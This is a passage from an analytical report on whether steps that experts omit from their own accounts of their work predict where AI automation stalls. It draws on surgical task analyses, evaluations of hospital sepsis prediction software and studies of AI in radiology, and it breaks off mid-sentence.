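Later papers on medical teaching treat the result as a general rule. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* says that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions, and *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* says that they recall about 30%. The studies of colonoscopy, cricothyrotomy and the shunt agree fairly well on this figure, but they come from overlapping research teams and together rely on the accounts of at most ten surgeons. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so with three surgeons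 the 73% represents 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

A longer operation can have a very long list of judgments. In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues (2021) studied heart bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. The researchers filmed one operation, divided it into 14 steps and showed a clip of each step to three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, they asked the experts about decisions, critical communications, possible problems and ways to prevent or solve them.

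The nine interviews produced 137 items: 33 decisions, 23 communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Taking the patient off the heart-lung machine involved five decisions and three critical communications, and all nine experts mentioned deciding when to do it. Other items concerned coordination, such as whether the perfusionist could leave the room and when to ask colleagues to be quiet. An interviewer who spoke only to surgeons could easily have missed some of these.

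However, the total of 137 does not measure difficulty. Dias and colleagues kept every item mentioned, including some that only one expert brought up. The decisions include which antibiotics to give, a routine choice that hospitals normally record. The total might have been higher if the researchers had interviewed nurses or visited a second hospital.

### How reliable is CTA?

A method is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if those results are true of the work. Much of the evidence on CTA's reliability and validity comes from people who developed or promoted it. Militello cites research in which practitioners told the same story about an incident three and five months after the first interview. She also cites research in which analysts mostly agreed on how to classify what people had said. In another study, independent nurses judged findings from CDM interviews accurate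 and useful.

These results are encouraging, but a person can give a consistent account that is wrong. Someone who has told a story once may later remember the telling better than the event. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to an older method related to the CDM, warns that the method relies on memory and that its reliability is questionable. A recording of the original incident would be a stronger check than a second interview.

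Militello and colleagues tested their three tools with 23 graduate students who had never done a CTA. All attended a two-hour introduction. Eleven then took a six-hour course in the tools, while the others planned their interviews however they liked. In the trained group's tables, 93% of the items concerned judgment or other mental skills. Experts rated 92% of this group's learning objectives for firefighting as accurate, but only 54% of those for electronic warfare, where the students had trouble with the terminology.

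However, the researchers found few differences between the two groups. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from simply asking about cues and judgments, which both groups knew to do. The groups were also small and their members' results varied widely, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

A forecaster would most want to know whether two analysts who study the same job find the same hidden subtasks. Militello and colleagues tried to measure this but gave up because raters needed too much guesswork to decide whether items matched. For example, one student had listed "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke". Two naval instructors who rated the importance of the students' changes to a training manual agreed on only 34% of them. They had served on different types of ship, where the same job can be very different. Findings from interviews in only one workplace could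 therefore be accurate there but wrong for the occupation as a whole.

Experts in the same specialty can also interpret and manage the same case differently, as *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* reports from 64 interviews with anaesthesiologists who had worked through simulated emergencies. With a single reference list, some reasonable differences will therefore count as omissions.

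The reference list for the cricothyrotomy has a related weakness. Campbell and colleagues, at the same university, based their own gold standard for the operation on CTA interviews with six surgeons. The 2014 study also involved six surgeons, including the three who were filmed. If the two lists share a source, the filmed surgeons' prompted interviews helped create the standard that the researchers used to score them. The 66% would then overestimate how much of the work a prompted expert describes. Any steps that none of the six mentioned would add to the overestimate.

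Larger samples would help, but they would take more time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis with only three surgeons. Preparation can add to this. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American society of endoscopic surgeons, allows about a month before the CTA interviews begin for two to four experts to work out the knowledge and skills that each step requires.

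Another way to test the findings is to teach them. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the CTA. On a model of the neck, the CTA group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the other group 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on written tests of knowledge. The surgeons who marked the practical test did not know who was in which group, but their checklist came from the CTA. The CTA group had practised with an aid based on the same checklist, and a surgeon from the original interviews had taught them. They would probably have scored better on that checklist even if it had included some unimportant steps.

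*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that found a large average benefit from teaching based on CTA, about 0.87 standard deviations. So CTA seems to find things that learners need, but those things are not necessarily obstacles for a machine.

### From an omitted step to a stall

Whether an omitted step could stall automation depends on what a machine would need to perform it. The steps below come from the surgical checklists and the heart surgery interviews. The assessments in the other two columns are illustrative because the researchers did not study AI.

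| Step | What a machine would need | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test the breathing tube's inflatable cuff before use | An instruction to do it, and the ability to handle the tube | Physical handling, not hidden knowledge |
| Check that the patient is breathing out carbon dioxide | The reading from a monitor | Little, if the system is connected to the monitor |
| Confirm by touch where to cut | A sense of touch or a good substitute | A missing input |
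| Judge how hard to push during a colonoscopy | Measurements of force, and knowledge of what is safe for this patient | A missing input, and perhaps a lack of ability |
| Keep the ventilator on until the perfusionist announces "full flow" | The announcement, or data from the pump | A missing input, but one that a data connection might supply |

The first two would be easy to add to a system's instructions. The steps that depend on touch are more likely to cause a lasting stall, unless a sensor can replace the surgeon's hand. But physical handling could stop a machine at almost every stage of an operation, including steps that every surgeon remembers to mention. A stall in surgery would therefore be weak evidence for hidden subtasks unless the machine could already do the physical work.

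Publishing a CTA can also make a step less hidden. Campbell and colleagues printed their whole checklist in a journal in 2011, from testing the cuff to securing the tube. A language model trained on medical literature may well be able to list those steps today, including some a surgeon would forget to mention, but it would still have no way to feel where to cut.

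## Sepsis: bedside cues and hospital alert systems

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are subtle and most can have other causes. Researchers began interviewing nurses about these signs in the early 1990s, but hospitals did not install sepsis prediction software on a large scale until the late 2010s.

The interviews don't match the software perfectly, because most of the interviews were about newborns and children, while most of the software monitors adults, whose vital signs are easier to compare with a standard range.

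### What newborn nurses notice

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method with nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before a blood test confirmed it, but at first they could not explain how. When they went back through particular cases, they described signs that the medical literature did not list. A few were the opposite of the signs doctors look for in adults.

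In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the method to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. It killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. Fourteen of the nurses interviewed had at least five years' experience in newborn intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts. Another five had one to three years' experience. Interviewers asked each nurse for a case where they had suspected the disease and were right, one where they were wrong, and one where they had missed it. The last two are useful because people asked about their skill tend to recall their successes.

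Militello divided each incident at the points where the nurse's assessment of the baby changed. She sorted the 117 changes by the nurse's level of concern, from 1 to 4. Two raters who coded a sample of the changes agreed well on cues and levels of concern, but less well on what the nurses had done. The figures below show how often nurses mentioned three early signs at each level.

| Cue | Level 1 (28 shifts) | Level 2 (20 shifts) | Level 3 (43 shifts) | Level 4 (26 shifts) |
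|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen growing larger | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Fluid drawn back from the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |

Nurses mentioned all three signs most often at level 2 and much less often at level 4. By then, other signs, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, could make the diagnosis clear. Textbooks of the time listed early and late signs together without distinguishing them.

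Almost any early sign could have a harmless explanation, so experienced nurses compared it with what was normal for that baby, searched the chart for other causes, and watched for the signs that should come next if the disease was developing. Militello condensed their reasoning into three rules. One or two early bowel signs meant watching more closely. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually meant calling a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign meant calling a doctor at once. A computer could easily apply these rules if somebody entered the signs.

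Militello was surprised to find few differences between the more and less experienced nurses. Even the less experienced nurses had worked for at least two years, and she suggested they might already have learned the necessary strategies. That group had only five nurses, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference. The small difference found matters less to a forecaster than to a teacher, because a cue that every competent nurse uses can still be missing from a job description and from a computer's inputs.

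### Doctors looking for sepsis in children

Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, interviewed 14 doctors at a children's hospital, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 incidents. The experts talked more than the novices about testing hypotheses and about patients who did not respond as expected. One important cue was capillary refill, which is how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses on it. Doctors assessed it in several ways and also felt whether a child's hands and feet were cold.

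The team built these cues into mannequin simulations. According to Militello, they wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice, used videos to show changes in the skin, and spoke through it in a child's altered voice. Some of these cues had been missing from earlier training because they were hard to reproduce, and software might not receive them for the same reason.

In *A validation argument for a simulation based training course* (2018), 18 doctors each worked through three of the sepsis simulations. They recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 attempts (35%). The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8. Because that interval includes 1 (no difference), the study does not establish that experts were better.

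The low success rate shows that software does not have to match a perfect doctor. But the designers deliberately made the cases hard, starting some early in the illness and disguising one as simple fluid loss, so doctors may do better with the usual mix of patients.

### Which cues reach the record

Most sepsis software gets its information from the electronic health record, where hospitals store test results, vital signs, orders and notes. *Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* (2022) describes interviews with 31 newborn intensive care clinicians at a hospital that was preparing to introduce such software. Every participant mentioned how much normal vital signs vary between babies. Clinicians called nurses the "eyes and ears" of sepsis recognition, because a nurse spends a 12-hour shift with only one or two babies. Some experienced nurses had a "gut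 feeling" that their colleagues generally trusted. Interviewees also reported that staff differed in how they documented what they saw.

The table sorts the main cues from these studies by whether a record is likely to contain them. The sorting is rough because hospitals record different things.

| Cue | What the record may contain | Can software use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, need for oxygen, pauses in breathing, slow heartbeat | Readings from monitors and charts | Yes |
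| Size of the abdomen, fluid from the stomach, hidden blood in the stool | A measurement or test result | Yes, once a nurse has checked |
| Skin colour, capillary refill, cold hands and feet, activity | A nurse's or doctor's written assessment | Partly, depending on how and when they write it |
| What is normal for this patient | Earlier vital signs, but less about alertness and behaviour | Partly |
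| The look of the baby | Perhaps a note that the nurse is worried | Rarely |

The third row is the least settled. A nurse writing in American Nurse describes a scale that turns eight bedside signs and five laboratory results into a score, which nurses can repeat every hour. Hospitals can therefore move some cues into the record without new technology. "The look of the baby" is harder to record because nurses use the phrase for an overall impression. If a nurse writes "looks unwell", the software receives her conclusion without the details behind it.

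The list may also overstate the importance of bedside cues, because Militello deliberately left laboratory results and diagnostic tests out of her framework to concentrate on what nurses perceive. Her study therefore can't show how much worse a system would perform if it had the tests but not the nurse's impression.

### What the interviews would have predicted

Nobody used the early interviews to publish a forecast about sepsis software. A forecaster who had sorted the cues in this way around 2015 could reasonably have predicted four things:

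- Software would detect sepsis late when the first change was in a patient's appearance or behaviour.
- It would learn about some cases from clinicians' own orders. A worried nurse or doctor may not write down the worry, but a request for a blood test puts it into the record.
- It would raise many false alarms, because the same reading means different things in different patients, and somebody would have to examine the patient to sort them out.
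- It would improve if hospitals recorded more bedside signs.

O\*NET's task list for registered nurses would not have led to these predictions. It combines monitoring, recording and reporting changes in a patient's condition in one statement, so a rater has no reason to ask whether nurses record everything they notice.

### The first Epic model

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model combined data from a patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100. Researchers usually judge such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

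Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Clinicians would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

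The two evaluations' results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. One researcher told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the first model.

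*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the second prediction by measuring how well the model did before clinicians suspected sepsis. It counted suspicion as starting with the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The data covered 77,582 hospital stays, again at Michigan.

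| Predictions included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In about 85% of the cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The model's score fell most when Kamran and colleagues removed predictions made after a blood culture order, which doctors may place when they strongly suspect sepsis. The researchers concluded that the model had relied partly on clinicians' intuition, as reflected in their orders.

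Their own comparison suggests this is only part of the explanation. They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories but no orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis early from less data.

### A better model using similar records

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used similar records but a more flexible method based on decision trees, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. This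 improvement suggests that missing bedside cues were not the main reason the first version failed.

The second model also did well before clinicians acted. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The record evidently contained useful early information that the first model did not use, so lack of ability is the better explanation for much of the first model's failure.

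Better inputs may also have helped. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists nurses' charted assessments among the second model's inputs. This matches the recommendation in the fourth prediction, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the assessments and how much from the new method or the local training.

The choice of what to predict also matters. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patients met the standard definition of sepsis, which developers often use to train their models. The clinicians worked from summaries alone, so seeing the patient cannot explain the earlier timing. A model trained to recognise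 the later moment may lag behind clinicians even when it has the same information.

False alarms remained common. Wong, Currey and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

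The rarity of sepsis can explain all these false alarms without reference to bedside cues. Suppose that 33 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, about the average in this study, and that a model flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will correctly flag 20 patients and wrongly flag 97, so only 17% of its alerts will be right. The interviews suggest that a nurse at the bedside could tell the 20 correct alerts from the 97 false ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend such bedside checks, but they did not test how well nurses do this.

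Their figures may also overstate the model's performance. The model was already in use, so its alerts could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This is less worrying because rates of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the model. A more basic problem is that the study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count cases that both the clinicians and the model missed.

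### Alerts and the people who handle them

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the first Epic model in the emergency department of one of these health systems. For half of about 600 patients, a warning appeared in the record and a pharmacist received a notification. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. So a model that performed poorly across a whole hospital could still be useful in one department with a pharmacist ready to act. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the pharmacist.

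*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists at Duke University Hospital developed a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and designed the procedure for acting on its predictions at the same time. The model estimated each patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and updated the estimate hourly. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the results on a screen, checked the charts and telephoned emergency doctors about high-risk patients.

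*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke put the system into use. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. The published rates of timely treatment date from before the system, so they cannot show whether it improved care.

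*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the Duke nurses had to learn when to call a busy doctor and how to present a computer's warning to someone who had already seen the patient. The system created this work, but an analyst could have expected something similar. The newborn intensive care clinicians interviewed in *Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* described delays when a nurse was already concerned. Some nurses hesitated to report a vague worry or to go over a colleague's head, and some concerns got lost between the nurse and the senior doctor. An alert can help in such cases even if the nurse learns nothing new from it, because it gives the nurse a reason to call.

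Nurses also received the alerts in a system at the University of California, San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that deaths among patients with sepsis fell after two emergency departments introduced the system. Nurses passed about 55% of alerts on to doctors, and the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics in time.

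The researchers chose nurses to receive the alerts because nurses open patients' charts often, not because of their ability to recognize a sick patient. A doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not see an alert that appears only in an open chart. Judging how well the nurses filtered the alerts would require knowing how many of those they held back were for patients who had sepsis.

The largest favourable results came from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored about 590,000 patients at five US hospitals. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In a companion study, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found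 that clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotic orders almost two hours earlier.

These comparisons were not randomised. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between patients. If doctors use unrecorded cues to decide which alerts to confirm, those cues could bias the estimate. Still, TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases and clinicians used it, a much better result than the first Epic model achieved at Michigan.

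A person still decides on treatment in all these systems, but this is weak evidence for hidden subtasks because the law requires a licensed clinician to prescribe antibiotics. The bedside check is better evidence, since hospitals could drop it if the alerts were accurate enough.

### Putting a nurse's judgment into the record

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial that introduced automatic alerts in stages across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, without machine learning. Among roughly 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment.

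Two of these signs are ordinary measurements. For the third, someone at the bedside must judge whether the patient is alert or confused and enter a score. The trial cannot isolate the effect of that score, but it shows that software can help without direct observation of the patient if a nurse records an assessment in time.

Newer models for children use similar information. Belfer's *Predicting sepsis before the crash* summarises a study of more than 2.3 million emergency visits in which models used the first four hours of data to predict sepsis up to 48 hours ahead. The inputs included the triage score, which staff assign on arrival based on how urgently a child seems to need care. An experienced nurse's first impression can affect that score even if the nurse never records what prompted the impression. The researchers tested the models on past records but did not use them in a hospital.

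Some systems that might seem to replace nurses' judgment therefore use it as an input. If a hospital relied on such a system and had nurses assess patients less often, the system would receive less information.

### A signal that nurses cannot see

Newborn intensive care, where the interviews began, provides the strongest evidence against relying on practitioners' cues alone. Before a premature baby shows clear signs of sepsis, its heart rate often becomes less variable, with brief periods of slowing. Nurses notice a marked drop in heart rate, and Militello listed such drops among the signs of infection. But nobody can judge from a bedside monitor how variability across thousands of heartbeats has changed over several hours.

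Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates*, tested a computer that calculates a risk score from a baby's heart rate. They monitored 3,003 very small babies in nine intensive care units and showed the score to clinicians for a randomly chosen half. In that half, 8.1% of the babies died, compared with 10.2% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies. The confidence interval only just excluded no effect, and the trial's main measure, days alive and off a ventilator, did not improve significantly. Even so, a randomised trial with fewer deaths is stronger evidence of benefit than most sepsis software has.

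The system had no access to a baby's colour, activity or general look, but it still added something because it used different information. Interviews with nurses would have correctly identified those cues as missing inputs, and a forecaster might have concluded that a computer without them could add little. Nurses went on assessing the babies in both groups of the trial, and the researchers let clinicians decide how to respond to a rising score. The missing cues were therefore a reason to expect people to stay involved, but a poor guide to whether the system would help them.

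## Radiology: reading images and the rest of the job

Radiology should be easier for AI because its main input is a digital image that software receives in full, whereas sepsis software often lacks signs that a nurse can see at the bedside. Radiology is also the subject of the best-known forecast about AI and a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most.

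### The forecast and the ten years since

Hinton had qualified the forecast by the time the ten years ended in 2026. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, an article on a University of Pennsylvania website, mentions an email to the New York Times in which Hinton admitted he had spoken too broadly. He now says the forecast was only about analysing images, and he expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient.

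The narrower forecast has come true for some kinds of image. Knowable Magazine describes tools that interpret images as well as radiologists, and sometimes better. The advice about training turned out badly, because US hospitals are now short of radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) found vacancy rates at a record high.

| US measure | Latest figure | Change | Source |
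|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training posts offered | 1,208 in 2025 | Up 4% in a year | Works in Progress |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026 | 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025 | Up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Caseloads | | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
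| AI devices cleared for radiology | About 1,050 in early 2026 | | Knowable Magazine |

AI does less of radiologists' work than you might expect from the number of products. According to Works in Progress, about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Most models check one type of image for one thing, such as a chest scan for a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. According to one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all, though the figure may well be higher now.

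### How much of the job is reading?

A common explanation for the shortage is that radiologists do much more than read images. How much more depends on how researchers measure it. Aristidou (2026), in *Reconfiguring work*, notes that O\*NET lists 30 tasks for radiologists, only one of which is performing or interpreting imaging.

Studies that time radiologists find that reading takes up a much larger share of their work. For *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area in 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and the rest on activities such as supervising scans, consulting other doctors and teaching. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) adds that the observer watched about 154 hours of daytime work and that other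 staff interrupted the radiologists six times an hour on average. A later study of 13 pediatric radiologists, *Workflow Interruptions and Effect on Study Interpretation Efficiency* (2022), found that they spent 52% of their time on interpretation.

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) gives the highest figure, 66.7%, which includes time spent performing procedures as well as interpreting images. Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, averaged the Vancouver results with those of a study that followed a single trainee specialising in brain scans. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* reports that the Vancouver radiologists spent 10.9% of their time on image-guided procedures. Adding this to the 36.4% they spent interpreting images gives about 47%. For the average to reach 66.7%, the trainee's share must have been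 about 86%. If each of the 15 people in the two studies counted equally, the average would be about 50%.

| Measure | What counts | Share of the job |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET task list | One statement out of 30 | 3% |
| Dhanoa and colleagues | Time interpreting images | 36% |
| *Workflow Interruptions and Effect on Study Interpretation Efficiency* | Time interpreting images | 52% |
| Langlotz | Time performing and interpreting studies | 67% |

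If AI could do everything in the middle column and nothing else, radiologists' exposure would be from 3% to 67%. No single figure suits every radiologist because their duties differ. For example, someone who reads scans from home at night has no trainees to teach, while a hospital radiologist on call has to answer the phone. Yu, Kansagra and Mongan (2014), in *The Radiologist's Workflow Environment*, counted an average of 72 calls in a 12-hour overnight shift, taking 108 minutes. Calls were more frequent in hours with more computed tomography (CT) scans, so if AI lets a hospital scan more patients, radiologists may also spend more time on the phone.

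Most of this other work isn't hidden. O\*NET lists conferring with other doctors, for example, so anyone who read the list could have seen that Hinton was talking about only part of the job. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a stronger claim in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. As of June 2025, Narayanan knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, and suggested that the model of a job as a bundle of tasks might therefore be incomplete. Narayanan argues that people find the model plausible for other people's jobs because they don't know the details. Dhanoa told DOTmed News that the radiology department had been a "black box" when Dhanoa was an emergency physician. Aristidou also argues that tasks depend on one another too closely to automate separately. These are good reasons to look for omitted steps, but they don't identify any.

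### From time shares to a workforce forecast

Langlotz's forecast for the next five years is an example of careful task-based forecasting without interviews. Langlotz divided radiologists' time into tasks, listed the AI applications that might affect each one, and estimated how much time each application would save or add. Langlotz then multiplied these effects together, assuming they were independent. The calculation below applies the main estimates to reading X-rays.

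| AI application | Effect on reading time | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist | −40% | 60% |
| Drafting the report | −20% | 48% |
| Marking possible abnormalities | −5% | 46% |
| Summarising the patient's history | −2% | 45% |
| Sorting scans by urgency and suggesting diagnoses | −1% each | 44% |
| Looking for additional conditions | +2% | 45% |

Radiologists would therefore spend 55% less time on X-rays. Without the first row, the saving would be only 26%, so more than half of the 55% saving depends on hospitals letting AI clear scans alone. The same method gives a saving of about a quarter for CT scans, where Langlotz expects AI to clear only 3%.

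Langlotz forecasts a 33% reduction in hours across the whole job, with a range of 14% to 49%. About 6 percentage points come from planning scans and communication. The other 27 or so come from performing and interpreting studies, which make up two-thirds of the job and would take 40% less time. If reading took up only 36% of the job, as in Vancouver, the same 40% saving would contribute about 15 points.

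Some of the inputs are optimistic. The 40% for X-rays comes from research on how many outpatient scans AI could clear, but Langlotz applies it to reading time for all X-rays. Normal scans are probably quicker to read than abnormal ones, so clearing 40% of scans would save less than 40% of the time. Langlotz also leaves out the work of monitoring AI systems and relies on personal judgment for several estimates that had no published measurements. The 20% for drafting reports has a little more support, including a study that found a 15% gain for X-rays. Langlotz says the overall results are probably at the upper end of what will happen.

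The last step is to estimate how the change in hours would affect jobs. Langlotz concludes that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the savings, but the model does not include growth. On the central estimate of 33% fewer hours per scan, the number of scans would have to grow by 49% in five years to keep total hours the same. CT and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 41% every five years, and imaging as a whole may have grown more slowly. If scans keep growing at 41%, total hours would fall slightly, and slower growth could make the fall substantial. On the lowest estimate of the savings, growth of 16% would keep hours steady. The shortage gives hospitals some room to absorb a fall in hours without cutting jobs, but the forecast of continued growth in demand for radiologists is less certain than it seems.

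### What the tools learned and what radiologists do

Langlotz's method takes each application's performance as given. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines what happened when a large US hospital checked the performance of five AI tools. The researchers spent 11 months of 2019 in the hospital's radiology department, where they carried out 22 interviews and watched 31 meetings in which senior radiologists assessed the tools.

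All five tools came with impressive results but disappointed when the department tried them on its own patients. One estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, with a reported AUROC of 0.989. Another looked for breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) and had scored 0.11 higher than radiologists. In the department's trial, a tool for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp.

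Lebovitz and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can record as an answer, such as "malignant" or "benign". Developers trained and tested the tools on such answers. Know-how is the practice radiologists use to reach an answer they can rely on. The radiologists who supplied the reference readings for the mammogram tool looked only at the current image, so that they and the AI would have the same information. In ordinary work, radiologists compare the current image with earlier mammograms, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no information about the patient.

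Comparing a scan with an earlier one is a hidden subtask but not a tacit one, and a developer could supply the earlier images, which hospitals already store. The study also can't show how much of the disappointment came from missing know-how. The brain tumour tool was trained on clean research images, and it seems to have highlighted the scalp simply because it couldn't handle messier ones. The department also judged some tools against the opinions of only one or two radiologists, who could be wrong.

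The department went ahead with three of the five tools, and missing know-how did not determine that choice either. Radiologists were willing to try the brain tumour tool because their existing way of measuring tumours was poor. They accepted errors from a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue because a radiologist would still read every X-ray. The future of the two breast cancer tools was uncertain, partly because nobody could tell whether the tool or the radiologist was right when they disagreed. The ultrasound tool also needed a radiologist to draw two boxes around each suspicious area, which took extra time.

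A second field study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists who used AI to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came with no explanation. Only one of the three departments consistently took the results into account, and its radiologists spent time checking how the AI had produced them.

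### An experiment with 227 radiologists

When fieldwork suggests that information is missing, an experiment can measure how much it matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray, while the history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

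The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists these predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history did. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not. The radiologist's task list does not include using the history this way.

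To find out why the AI's predictions didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined two sources of evidence. In simplified form, the model is:

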